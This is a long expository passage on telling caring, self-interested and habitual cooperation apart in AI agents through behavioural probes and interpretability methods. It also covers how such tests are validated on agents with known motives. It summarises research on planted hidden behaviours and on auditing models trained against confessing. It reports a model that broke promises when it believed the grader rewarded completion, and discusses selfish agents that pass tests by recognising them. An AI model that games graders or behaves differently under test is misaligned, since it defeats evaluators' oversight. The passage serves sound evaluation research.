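Even a perfectly rational agent can be unpredictable in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents that choose optimally according to an internal model of the world, which correctly predicts the results of every action in the environment where they were observed. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure affects the outcome, and two different internal models fit all the observations equally well. The AI then has to treat patients who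 are also taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the first treatment would succeed 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Under the other, the rates would be 80 and 40 per cent, so an observer couldn't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose.

Two cooperative agents might both want their partners to do well and agree about everything that happened in the selection environment, yet disagree about whether their help still benefits a partner on a new kind of job. Only one would help, and a tester might mistake the difference in belief for a difference in concern.

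Bellot and colleagues also show that an agent is generally easier to predict if the new conditions were already common in the environment where the observer watched it, and that watching it perform well in more environments tightens the limits on what it might do elsewhere. But if the agent knows only that some part of its world has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice. An operator is therefore much better placed to predict what an agent will do if they can say in advance how the job will differ from the tests.

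B and E are a harder case, because they would behave alike in every donation game, including those that nobody has tried. The difference matters to an operator only because evolved agents have descendants and developers modify the agents they keep. A mutation that made E's expectations responsive to evidence would end its cooperation as soon as helping stopped benefiting it, whereas the same change in B would leave its concern for its partner intact. The operator therefore has a reason to find out which agent they have, even though they would have to look inside it to do so.

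## Looking for the motive inside the agent

B and E help in the same donation games, but the information that leads them to help follows different paths through their networks. Suppose helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. B values the partner's gain at 1.8, while E places no value on that gain but expects to get 1.8 back, so helping has a net value of 0.8 for both. The partner's gain affects E's choice only through E's forecast of its own later gain. If an experimenter blocked that forecast from influencing the choice, E would refuse to help, while B would still help.

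### Three routes to the same act

In a terminal cooperator, information about the partner's welfare directly affects the choice. An instrumental cooperator chooses based on a forecast of its own later gains. That forecast may or may not use information about the partner's welfare; an agent facing a GRIM partner, for example, can predict returned help from the rules alone. A habitual cooperator helps in response to a cue, such as the green light, without using welfare information or a forecast. The table gives the predictions for a round in which all three agents would normally help.

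| Change inside the agent | B, terminal | E, instrumental | D, habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the forecast of its own later gains to zero | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| Set the partner's gain to zero and let the rest of the network respond | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| Set the partner's gain to zero but hold the forecast at its normal value | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Remove the cue | Helps | Helps | Refuses |

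Removing the partner's gain doesn't separate B from E, because E computes its forecast from that gain. The experimenter has to hold the forecast fixed as well. A mixed agent such as C should become less willing to help when either signal is removed, so the experimenter needs to measure the effect at several cost-benefit ratios.

### Finding the signals

Each unit in a neural network outputs a number, called its activation, at each step. A probe classifier (unrelated to the test situations called probes) is a simple program that learns to predict some fact from these activations. The experimenter runs the frozen agent through several thousand rounds and records the activations and the amount the partner stood to gain in each. The classifier is the weighted sum of activations that best predicts that amount. The experimenter tests it on new rounds, then trains and tests a second classifier for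 the expected return.

The experimenter has to vary the partner's gain and the agent's return independently in the training rounds. If the two go together in 95 per cent of rounds, as they might in the selection environment, a classifier that detects only the agent's expected return will still be right about the partner's gain 95 per cent of the time. When the two vary independently, it will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

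This remedy fails for E because the experimenter can vary the actual return but not E's expectation of it, which follows the partner's gain regardless of the evidence. The experimenter can instead train the classifier without any partners, using crops that ripen later and other sources of future gain, and then apply it while the agent is deciding whether to help. If it detects a large expected gain when nobody can return the help, the agent probably expects something back. For B, it should detect almost none. The method assumes that the agent represents gains from partners in the same way as gains from crops, and E may not.

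It also helps to know whether the agent's network can look ahead and forecast a return. It may be able to even without a component built for planning, which evolved networks usually lack. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning in a network without such a component. Their agent had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. For each square, they trained classifiers to predict from the network's activations the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

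These paths changed as the agent computed. In some levels, it first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the paths they read from its network came to match its later moves more closely. An instrumental cooperator needs this kind of foresight, but this agent was trained rather than evolved, and Sokoban has no partner to cooperate with.

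### Why a readable signal may be idle

A classifier shows that a network contains information, but not that the agent uses it. The experimenter trained the classifier, and the agent has no access to it. If a display shows the partner's gain, the first layers of the network may carry that number forward with everything else on the display, without it affecting the units that select the action.

Bush and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by training a second set of classifiers on the picture of the board instead of the agent's activations. These did far worse, so the network had computed information that a simple classifier couldn't read from its input. To test whether this information affected the agent's behaviour, they built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path and normally took the short one. They then altered the activations to mark the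 short path as "never" and the start of the long path as the way to go. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts. They also tried to steer the route of a box in another 200 levels, and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent.

Random changes of about the same size worked in 28 to 34 per cent of attempts for the agent's path and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's. Without this comparison, an experimenter might have taken a 30 per cent success rate as evidence that the signal mattered.

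An agent may use information about its partner without caring about the partner. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other, and gave both mice water only when they succeeded. They also trained pairs of artificial agents on a similar task. The agents' networks learned to represent information about the partner, and some units encoded the decision to hold back or go ahead. Disrupting those units made the agents cooperate less successfully. But a wholly selfish agent would need the same signals, because it has to know what its partner is doing to get any reward.

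To look for concern, an experimenter has to find a signal for what the partner gains, not just for where the partner is or what it is about to do. Two related studies do not identify such a signal. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, found patterns of activity that interacting artificial agents shared, and disrupting the components behind them substantially reduced the agents' social actions. *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior* combines brain recordings from cooperating animals with inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers could read from the prefrontal cortex both the values inferred from the animals' choices and a map of how valuable each position of the partner was.

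### Replacing and deleting signals

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a signal by running the agent in two rounds that differ in one respect and copying chosen activations from one round into the other. For example, the agent might see a partner who will gain 3 units, while the activations that carry the partner's gain are copied from a round in which the partner gains nothing. If the agent then refuses to help, those activations affect its choice. Copying in the opposite direction should make the agent help a partner who gains nothing.

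The experimenter deletes a signal by fixing it at its average, so that it no longer varies from round to round. This can make a caring agent help more often instead of refusing. When helping costs 1, B helps a partner who will gain 3 and refuses one who will gain only 1. If the experimenter fixes the signal at 2, B values the gain at 1.2 in both cases and helps both partners. The experimenter should therefore measure whether B's helping still depends on what the partner gains.

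Deletion can also damage abilities unrelated to motives. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for units that predict success by training a classifier to estimate, from a model's activations before it began its answer, how likely it was to solve a problem. The classifier needed fewer than 1 per cent of the units in a layer. Xu and colleagues then set the top 1 per cent of these "value neurons" to zero in one layer at a time. The share of maths problems the model solved fell from 75.2 per cent to 20.3 per cent, averaged across four layers. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units left it at 74.6 per cent.

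Factual recall, which Xu and colleagues tested in only one layer, hardly changed, with one score rising by 3.6 points and another falling by 3.0. They call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the units they chose may overlap with units that simply have large activations. The result is about maths, but it suggests that a forecast of success can be encoded in few enough units to delete. It also suggests that a tester could misinterpret such a deletion, because an agent that stops helping afterwards may have lost either its reason for helping or its ability to work anything out.

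Non-social choices can separate these cases. A is selfish and patient, while C has some concern and some patience. Both would normally plant crops and help a GRIM partner at a cost-benefit ratio of 0.2. The experimenter could then delete the forecast of later gains in both.

| Task after the deletion | A | C | An agent that the deletion has damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a crop that ripens at once | Plants | Plants | Often fails |
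| Plant a crop that ripens next round | Stops | Stops | Stops or acts erratically |
| Help at a ratio of 0.2 | Stops | Continues | Stops or acts erratically |

The task with the crop that ripens at once tests whether the agent can still choose sensibly. If the agent keeps planting the slower crop, the deletion missed its target, and the result for helping means nothing. The experimenter should also repeat all three tasks after deleting the same number of randomly chosen units.

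### Generosity inside a language model

Researchers have come closest to this procedure with language models, which are trained rather than evolved. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 100 units to divide with an anonymous recipient. The model gave away 46.4 per cent on average. This rose to 49.1 per cent when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and fell to 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it a selfish one.

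Language models pack many signals into the same units, so Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers selected the 2,048 features that most consistently distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one across nine wordings. They then grouped some of the features by whether they were more active in quick, associative tasks or in tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

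Patching reasoning-linked features from the selfish prompt into the generous one lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Patching features linked to quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching a random group of other selected features lowered it by 0.6. So a fairly small group of features affected giving, and most of the effect came from features that are also active during deliberate reasoning.

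Zhang and colleagues then built a steering vector, a fixed change to the activations that pushes the model from its selfish pattern towards its generous one. They applied it with neutral prompts in other games, including the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it. The model invested 16.4 per cent without steering, 43.2 per cent with it and 2.8 per cent when they reversed the vector. Steering had almost no effect on three non-social puzzles that also needed numerical answers.

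Two other results count against the interpretation that steering increased the model's concern for others. Steering raised giving even when the recipient got only a quarter of each unit the model gave up. That is a cost-benefit ratio of 4, so an agent that weighs payoffs as in the donation game would give nothing unless it valued the recipient's units at least four times as much as its own. Steering also raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. A responder who cared more about the proposer should accept lower offers, because rejecting an offer costs the proposer money. Both results fit a norm of equal sharing better than a larger concern weight. The rise in trust-game investment could come from generosity or from a stronger expectation of getting money back.

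Zhang and colleagues suggest that the features may have more to do with avoiding guilt than with the pleasure of giving, because nearly 90 per cent of those linked to emotional words were negative. But they report that changing the emotional features had little effect on how much the model gave, so those features probably weren't driving the gifts.

A vector built by telling a model to play a generous character may also include components for following instructions that play no part in the model's ordinary choices. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the values that language models express unprompted with those they express on instruction. Some neurons serve both and others serve only one, and amplifying either kind can make a model express a value. An evolved agent has no persona to switch on, so the experimenter would instead compare rounds that differ in the partner's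 payoff.

The strength of the steering also matters. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model towards altruism raised its average gift from 15 dollars out of 100 to as much as 55. Under strong steering, its stated reasons and final choices sometimes disagreed, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. A network's behaviour in that condition is poor evidence of its normal motives. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using only activations that the agent has produced in a real round.

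### An evolved reward that one can read

An experimenter can make the search easier by evolving the motive in a separate part of the agent. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gave each agent two networks. The policy network chose actions and learned from reward during the agent's life. The reward network supplied part of that reward and changed only through evolution.

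Five agents at a time played one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grew only if someone left the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earned the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only where others still stood nearby, so greedy picking ruined the orchard. The policy's total reward was the apples it collected, minus any penalties, plus an amount u from the reward network:

u = o₁h₁ + o₂h₂.

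Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the reward network's only two hidden units, and o₁ and o₂ are the weights on them. Each hidden unit multiplies all five players' recent rewards by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs zero if the sum is negative.

Agents without a reward network scored a total of about zero in Cleanup. Giving each agent its own evolved reward network didn't help when agents met at random, because selection favoured selfish agents. Wang and colleagues then evolved the reward networks as a separate population. All five players in an episode shared one reward network, which reproduced according to the group's total score, while each policy reproduced according to its own score. These agents did about as well as agents that had their own reward networks and mostly met others as cooperative as themselves.

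The network had so few weights that Wang and colleagues could inspect the evolved values directly. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights was close to zero, and they concluded that it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Such a network can make other players' gains welcome up to a point and unwelcome beyond it, so the agent has no single concern weight. Wang and colleagues think this kind of reward may have restrained overpicking.

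For a simpler network, one can calculate the concern weight, α, from the network's own weights. In one version, the reward network received a running tally of each player's rewards that shrank by 2.5 per cent at every step. A single apple therefore adds 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + …, or 40 units, to its eater's tally over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hidden unit is active and turns each unit of any player's tally into 0.0125 units of reward. Ignoring discounting, a partner's apple is then worth 40 × 0.0125 = 0.5 to the agent, and its own apple is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. That makes α one third, which is substantial concern for the partner even though a weight of 0.0125 looks negligible.

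But this concern for others is in the reward, and a policy may not pursue the reward that trained it. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. Similarly, a policy rewarded when other players collect apples in Cleanup might have learned only to clean whenever it sees waste, in which case its cooperation would be a habit. Wang and colleagues examined the reward network but didn't look for the motive in the policy.

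Their design would make that fairly easy. The policy network receives the latest u as an input at each step, so an experimenter could freeze the agent and replace u with its value from a round in which the other players got nothing. If the agent cleans just as much, its choice doesn't depend on that input, though it might still be watching the other players through its view of the field.

The agents also contain signals that an experimenter can read but that the agents don't use to choose actions. One output of each agent's network predicts the apples it will collect, and another predicts its future u. Both predictions help train the policy, but a separate output selects actions, so overwriting the predictions once learning is frozen wouldn't change what the agent does. To find a forecast that affects the agent's actions, the experimenter has to look earlier in the network, in the memory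 that all these outputs share.

### The same gifts, different brains

Brain imaging offers some evidence that people can behave the same way from different motives. Researchers in Zurich scanned the brains of 34 people as they divided money between themselves and a partner, and reported the results in 2016. Beforehand, 18 of them had watched one partner receive painful shocks, which was meant to arouse empathy. The other 16 had a partner who gave up money to spare them shocks, which was meant to arouse a wish to repay kindness. Everyone received the same number of shocks. Both groups then gave more often to that partner than to a neutral one, with no detectable difference in the size of the increase.

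The researchers first compared how active three brain regions were. A program using those activity levels identified the motive correctly 55.2 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. They then estimated how strongly each region influenced the others. A program trained on the other participants used these connections to identify a person's motive with 68.4 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 77 per cent when the program used only the three most informative connections. The most informative connection ran from the anterior insula, which responds to one's own and others' pain, to the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. This connection was strongly positive in people repaying kindness and slightly negative in people acting from empathy.

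This result is useful to testers of artificial agents because the motive could be identified from how the brain regions affected one another, though not from their activity levels. But predictions based on the full set of connections were still wrong for roughly one person in three, and the 77 per cent is probably optimistic, because the researchers tried several sets of connections and highlighted the best. People with different motives may also have behaved slightly differently. When the researchers combined each person's giving to the neutral partner with the increase for the other partner, they could identify the motive from behaviour alone 64.2 per cent of the time, just short of statistical significance.

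The experiment also didn't compare terminal with instrumental cooperation. The people repaying kindness were responding to a past favour, and nothing suggests they were trying to earn a future one. The researchers didn't alter any connection to see whether giving changed, either. The program may have detected what participants had just been through rather than their motives, since watching someone suffer and being rescued are different experiences.

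*The bright and dark sides of egoism* examines something closer to an instrumental motive. It reanalyses scans of 31 people who helped either out of empathy alone or with a money bonus added. Helping from empathy alone activated the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex more strongly, while helping with the bonus activated a region that earlier research had linked to taking another person's perspective and overcoming selfish impulses. These are average differences between conditions, so they don't show that a scan can reveal an individual's motive.

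### Networks that resist inspection

Bush and colleagues could use the layout of their agent's network as a guide, because it had a set of units for each square of the board. Classifiers that read only one square's units did nearly as well as classifiers that also read its neighbours'. Selection depends on a network's behaviour, so it doesn't favour a tidy layout. An evolved agent might spread its representation of the partner's gain across hundreds of units that also carry other information, so that silencing any one of them has no visible effect. Sparse autoencoders were developed to separate signals mixed in this way, and a simulation can supply as many recorded rounds as they need, but there is no guarantee that any of the resulting features will represent the partner's gain.

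A network may also contain more than one pathway for the same signal. Suppose that two units carry the forecast and either is enough to make the agent help. An experimenter who silences 200 units one at a time will see no change and wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't rely on a forecast. Testing every pair would take 19,900 trials and would still miss the forecast if there were a third pathway. A better check is to train a new classifier after each deletion. If it can still recover the forecast, the experimenter should delete the remaining signal and test again. Continued helping is evidence against an instrumental motive only once no classifier can recover the forecast.

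These problems don't arise in very small networks, but such networks are also unlikely to have a motive. The token-pushing robots in Lausanne, for example, had fewer than 15 neurons, so a computer could try silencing every combination of them, at most 16,384 in all.

As with any other test, experimenters should not use inspection results to choose parents, because selection will then favour selfish agents whose forecasts the classifier happens to miss.

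The hardest case is an agent whose forecast of returned help has merged with its concern for its partner. The agent may have first valued its partner's gains as a means to getting help back and later as an end, and its network may now mark them as good with the same signal it uses for a ripe crop. People have something like this shared signal. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review that includes 32 brain-imaging studies, describes a region at the front of the brain that computes the value of an altruistic act and often tracks the value of outcomes for others. If an agent has a single signal for everything good, a classifier trained on crops might respond to the partner's gain even when the agent expects nothing back. Training the classifier to distinguish gains now from gains later guards against this, but only if the agent's network still makes that distinction.

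E could also defeat the classifier by representing expected returns from partners in internal units that it uses for nothing else. The experimenter would then find a number that rises by 0.6 for every unit the partner gains and pushes E towards helping, exactly as a number in B does. To count as an expectation, E's number should affect other choices as well. For example, an agent that expects 1.8 units to arrive should be willing to pay a little for a container to store them in. If E buys the container and B doesn't, they do differ in motive, and the experimenter has found a behavioural test that no donation game could provide.

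If looking inside the agent can't separate the two motives, "expects a return" and "cares about the partner" may be two descriptions of the same wiring. Either way, the operator can test whether the cooperation would survive mutation by making 1,000 mutated copies of the agent, letting them learn in a world where helping never brings a return, and counting how many still help.

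## Checking the tests on agents with known motives and reaching a verdict

To judge how strongly helping in the last round indicates concern, the tester needs to know how often caring agents and selfish agents each help in that round. If 90 per cent of caring agents and 20 per cent of selfish ones help, the result favours concern by 4.5 to 1. If 80 per cent of selfish agents help, it favours concern by only about 1.1 to 1. The tester can't measure these rates in evolved agents, because nobody knows their motives, and therefore has to run the same probes on agents that an experimenter has built to cooperate for known reasons.

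### Building the agents

To build a terminal cooperator, the experimenter trains a network by trial and error on a reward equal to the network's own payoff plus α times its partner's. In some training rounds the partner should gain and return nothing, and in others the network should receive a return even though the partner gained nothing. If the partner's gain and the return always occurred together, the network could learn to pursue either one, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

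Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, notes that a selfish learner facing a tit-for-tat partner learns to cooperate until the last round of a fixed-length game. If the experimenter varies the length and shows the agent how many rounds remain, the agent can learn both to help so that it will be helped in return and to recognize when no help will follow.

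To create a habitual cooperator, the experimenter uses no reward and trains the network to copy a fixed response, such as helping whenever the partner's light is green and the cost-benefit ratio r is at most 0.60.

Training an agent on a chosen reward doesn't guarantee that it will have the intended motive. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to collect a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but it still influenced the agent, which reached the goal less often than in an identical grid without a key. An agent trained to be selfish might likewise remain drawn to helping when helping no longer benefits it.

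The experimenter can be surer of the motive of a hand-written program than of a trained network's. The program calculates its own payoffs from helping and refusing, adds α times the partner's payoff to each, and picks the action with the larger total. Its internals are nothing like an evolved network's, but if a probe gives the wrong result for it, the probe is at fault. A wrong result for a trained network could also mean that the training failed.

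### Randomised social preferences

Baker's method can produce caring and selfish agents from a single network. At the start of each training episode, a program randomly grouped the players and set how much of one another's reward the members of each group would share. A player alone in its group kept all of its own reward. Each player saw these sharing weights with random noise added, along with a measure of how unreliable its view was. Because the network received the weights as an input, Baker could later set that input to show an agent sharing no reward with anyone, and watch it play the original, selfish game.

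That game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner lost 2. This is the donation game with c = 2 and b = 4, so r is 0.5. During training, each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, which gives a fully patient player a continuation weight of 0.9 and a good reason to cooperate with anyone who reciprocates. Agents trained only on their own rewards still learned to always defect. Those trained with random sharing cooperated with each other and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a three-player version, they also adjusted their behaviour towards partners they had never played, based on how they had seen those partners treat others.

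With this design, an experimenter can set the concern weight by changing an input. A player that weights its own reward at 62.5 per cent and its partner's at 37.5 per cent has an α of 0.6. The same network given weights of 100 and 0 has an α of zero. Since the two agents share every connection, few differences other than concern could explain why a probe separates them.

It is less clear why the agents reciprocate in the selfish setting. They may expect a return, or they may carry over a way of treating partners from episodes in which they shared rewards. Baker's agents could see which round they were in but not how long the game would last, so they never faced an announced ending. A tester could use the last-round probe to find out which agents are instrumental, but could not then use those agents to measure the probe's error rate. It would be better to train the agents further in selfish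 games whose length they can see.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes later work in which each agent had a fixed social value orientation, a preference that psychologists write as an angle. At 0 degrees an agent cares only about its own payoff, and at 45 degrees it weights both payoffs equally. The researchers trained agents at −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, along with ordinary selfish agents for comparison. If the reward weights the agent's own payoff by the cosine of the angle and the partner's by the sine, α is the tangent. An angle of 60 degrees then gives an α of 1.73, while an agent like B, with an α of 0.6, would need about 31 degrees. The agents learned clearly different ways of playing, as the researchers intended, but a tester needs agents that play alike until the probe begins.

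### Matching the agents and hiding the labels

If caring agents helped in 95 per cent of ordinary rounds and selfish agents in 70 per cent, a tester could tell them apart without a probe, and the measured error rates would be far too low. The experimenter should therefore adjust the built agents until they help equally often at each value of r, react the same way to a refusal, and choose with the same amount of randomness.

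In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) matched language models in this way. (Researchers usually call a model deliberately trained to show some behaviour a "model organism".) The team used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any conversation about the military. They then adjusted the amount of training until almost every version showed its quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

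After matching, a colleague gives the built and evolved agents code numbers and mixes them together. The tester runs every probe and applies the written rule for interpreting the results before learning which agent is which. Some of the built agents should have mixed motives, like C, because a tester who expects only pure types may classify every agent as one of those types.

If none of 20 agents built to be selfish passes a probe, the true pass rate for such agents could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 agents with no passes. Copies of one agent count as one, so each of the 59 needs its own training run.

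### What happened when researchers planted goals

People are bad at recognising an agent's goals from impressions. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. A hundred people then tried to identify each agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. They were right 53 per cent of the time with video clips of the agent in a similar situation, but only 22.5 to 34.9 per cent of the time with the other explanations, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

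Even with the clips, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one about as often as they recognised it. When the explanation was a sentence describing the agent's next move, people who felt more confident were right less often. This is another reason to decide how to interpret a probe's results before running it.

Towers and colleagues also recorded which goals people confused with which. Anyone testing cooperation needs the same breakdown, because a probe with 80 per cent overall accuracy could classify every selfish agent correctly but misclassify most habitual ones.

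*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closer to checking a test of motives. The researchers wanted to know whether language models do what their users and developers want or whatever the automated grader rewards. They trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then changed what each version believed by training it on invented documents about, for example, which style of code the grader prefers.

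Their first test failed because the models changed their style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. When a model trained to please the leadership learned that European law required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too. The researchers could tell that the test had failed only because they knew what each model was supposed to be pursuing.

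In the revised test, the documents gave two authorities opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learned those preferences swapped. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three models. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the models, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the model, not the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and separate checks had shown that the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. The researchers may be right, but a tester who blames every miss on the model will report an error rate of zero. Testers should write down and apply a rule for excluding badly built agents before running the probe.

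Højmark and colleagues then tested training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, whose motives they didn't know. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. This is good evidence that the later model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. It doesn't show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and they say that their definition covers both. A test can therefore perform well on agents with known motives and still fail to distinguish terminal from instrumental explanations.

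Error rates also depend on how the experimenter plants the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An investigator language model questioned each one and then made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool.

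Averaged over the tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3 per cent for the most easily audited models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was only 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. To test cooperation, the tester needs to know how often a probe detects concern when it is present and how often it reports concern in an agent that has none.

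### Whether the error rates carry over to evolved agents

A built agent acquires its motive through short, concentrated training, which can make the motive unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that, in 33 such models, researchers could tell what the training was about by comparing activations before and after it, even on unrelated text. An evolved agent's motive develops over many generations along with its other traits, so there may be no earlier version that differs only in lacking the motive.

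Szablewski and colleagues matched their models on how strongly they showed each quirk, but four methods of reading the models' internals revealed the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training, and usually much harder when the model had learned it by imitating another model. Both processes are less artificial than adding a quirk at the end, though neither is evolution.

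Building an agent can also make its motive harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined published models with a hidden decision rule and found that many had become worse at conversation and reasoned in recognisably different ways. They retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, after which a tool that translates activations into words recovered the rule better. The improvement tended to be largest in models whose general abilities had recovered most. Built agents may therefore be easier or harder to read than evolved ones, and the tester can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment.

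Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking that a built model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities and otherwise behaves normally. For a cooperator, these abilities would include planting crops and navigating as well as the evolved agents do.

Most of this evidence concerns language models and methods of reading internals, so probes of behaviour may vary less, but the tester should not assume so. The tester should build each motive in several ways and use the least favourable rate. If selfish agents built in four ways pass the last-round probe 10, 15, 20 and 35 per cent of the time, the tester should use 35 per cent.

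It would also help to check the tests on agents that have known motives and have been through selection. Wang and colleagues' Cleanup and Harvest agents are a starting point because they had separate reward and policy networks. An experimenter could fix the reward network, with α at 0.6 in some runs and zero in others, and let evolution and learning shape only the policies. Those policies would have some of the arbitrary features that selection leaves. The original reward networks had such features too. Their weights on different players' rewards ended up at arbitrary positive values, because partners changed at random and selection hardly acted on the differences.

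The experimenter would still have to check that each policy pursued its reward. The set should also include selfish agents trained to help whenever they see signs of a test. Without them, the measured error rates would leave out selfish agents that pass by recognizing the test, which is the failure that matters most in a sophisticated agent.

### An invented case

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, the tester gives an evolved agent a 30 per cent chance of being a terminal cooperator, a 40 per cent chance of being instrumental and a 30 per cent chance of being habitual. The agent then helps in an announced last round. Next, the tester restores the later rounds but stops the agent's help from reaching its partner, though the partner still responds as if it had been helped. The agent stops helping. The table includes the rates at which agents with known motives did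 the same.

| | Terminal | Instrumental | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before testing | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Known agents that help in the last round | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance after the agent helps | 46% | 14% | 41% |
| Known agents that stop when help misses the partner | 85% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance after the agent stops | 78% | 14% | 8% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting chance of each explanation by the rate at which it produces the observed result, and divides each product by their total. For the last round, the products are 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 and 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. They add up to 0.59, so the chance of the first explanation becomes 0.27/0.59, or about 46 per cent. The three chances in that row add up to 101 because of rounding. The second result updates these chances in the same way.

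The second probe, which stopped the agent's help from reaching its partner, provided most of the evidence separating terminal from habitual cooperation. The last-round probe provided little. But after the second probe, the chance of an instrumental motive was still 14 per cent, because half of the known instrumental agents also stopped helping when their help didn't arrive. They didn't believe that a partner who had gained nothing would repay them.

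Other results would have changed the verdict. If the agent had refused to help in the last round, its cooperation would most likely have been instrumental, at about 78 per cent, with habitual at 15 per cent and terminal at 7 per cent. If it had helped in the last round and kept helping when its help did not reach the partner, habit would have been the most likely explanation, at 73 per cent.

The verdict depends a good deal on the starting probability assigned to each motive, which is a matter of judgement. Evolutionary arguments about which motive is likelier are inconclusive, as Stich's reply to Sober and Wilson shows, and one run may produce agents with different motives. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports that agents trained among others with varied social preferences performed particularly well, and suggests that selection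 may favour such variety.

A sceptic who started with probabilities of 10 per cent for terminal, 60 per cent for instrumental and 30 per cent for habitual cooperation would reach only 48 per cent for terminal after the same two results. The tester should therefore also report the strength of the evidence. A terminal cooperator produces this pair of results 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 per cent of the time, and an instrumental one produces it 0.20 × 0.50 = 10 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 7.7 to 1, which readers can apply to their own starting probabilities.

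### When both tests fail for the same reason

Multiplying the rates assumes that, among agents with the same motive, those that help in the last round are no more likely than the others to stop when their help misses the partner. This assumption would fail if some agents recognised the tests. Suppose that 20 per cent of instrumental cooperators recognise every test and do what a caring agent would do, while the others always refuse in the last round. Instrumental agents would still pass the last-round probe 20 per cent of the time. In the second probe, 50 per cent of them could still stop, if enough of the others stopped for reasons of their own. But every instrumental agent that passed the last-round probe would also pass the second.

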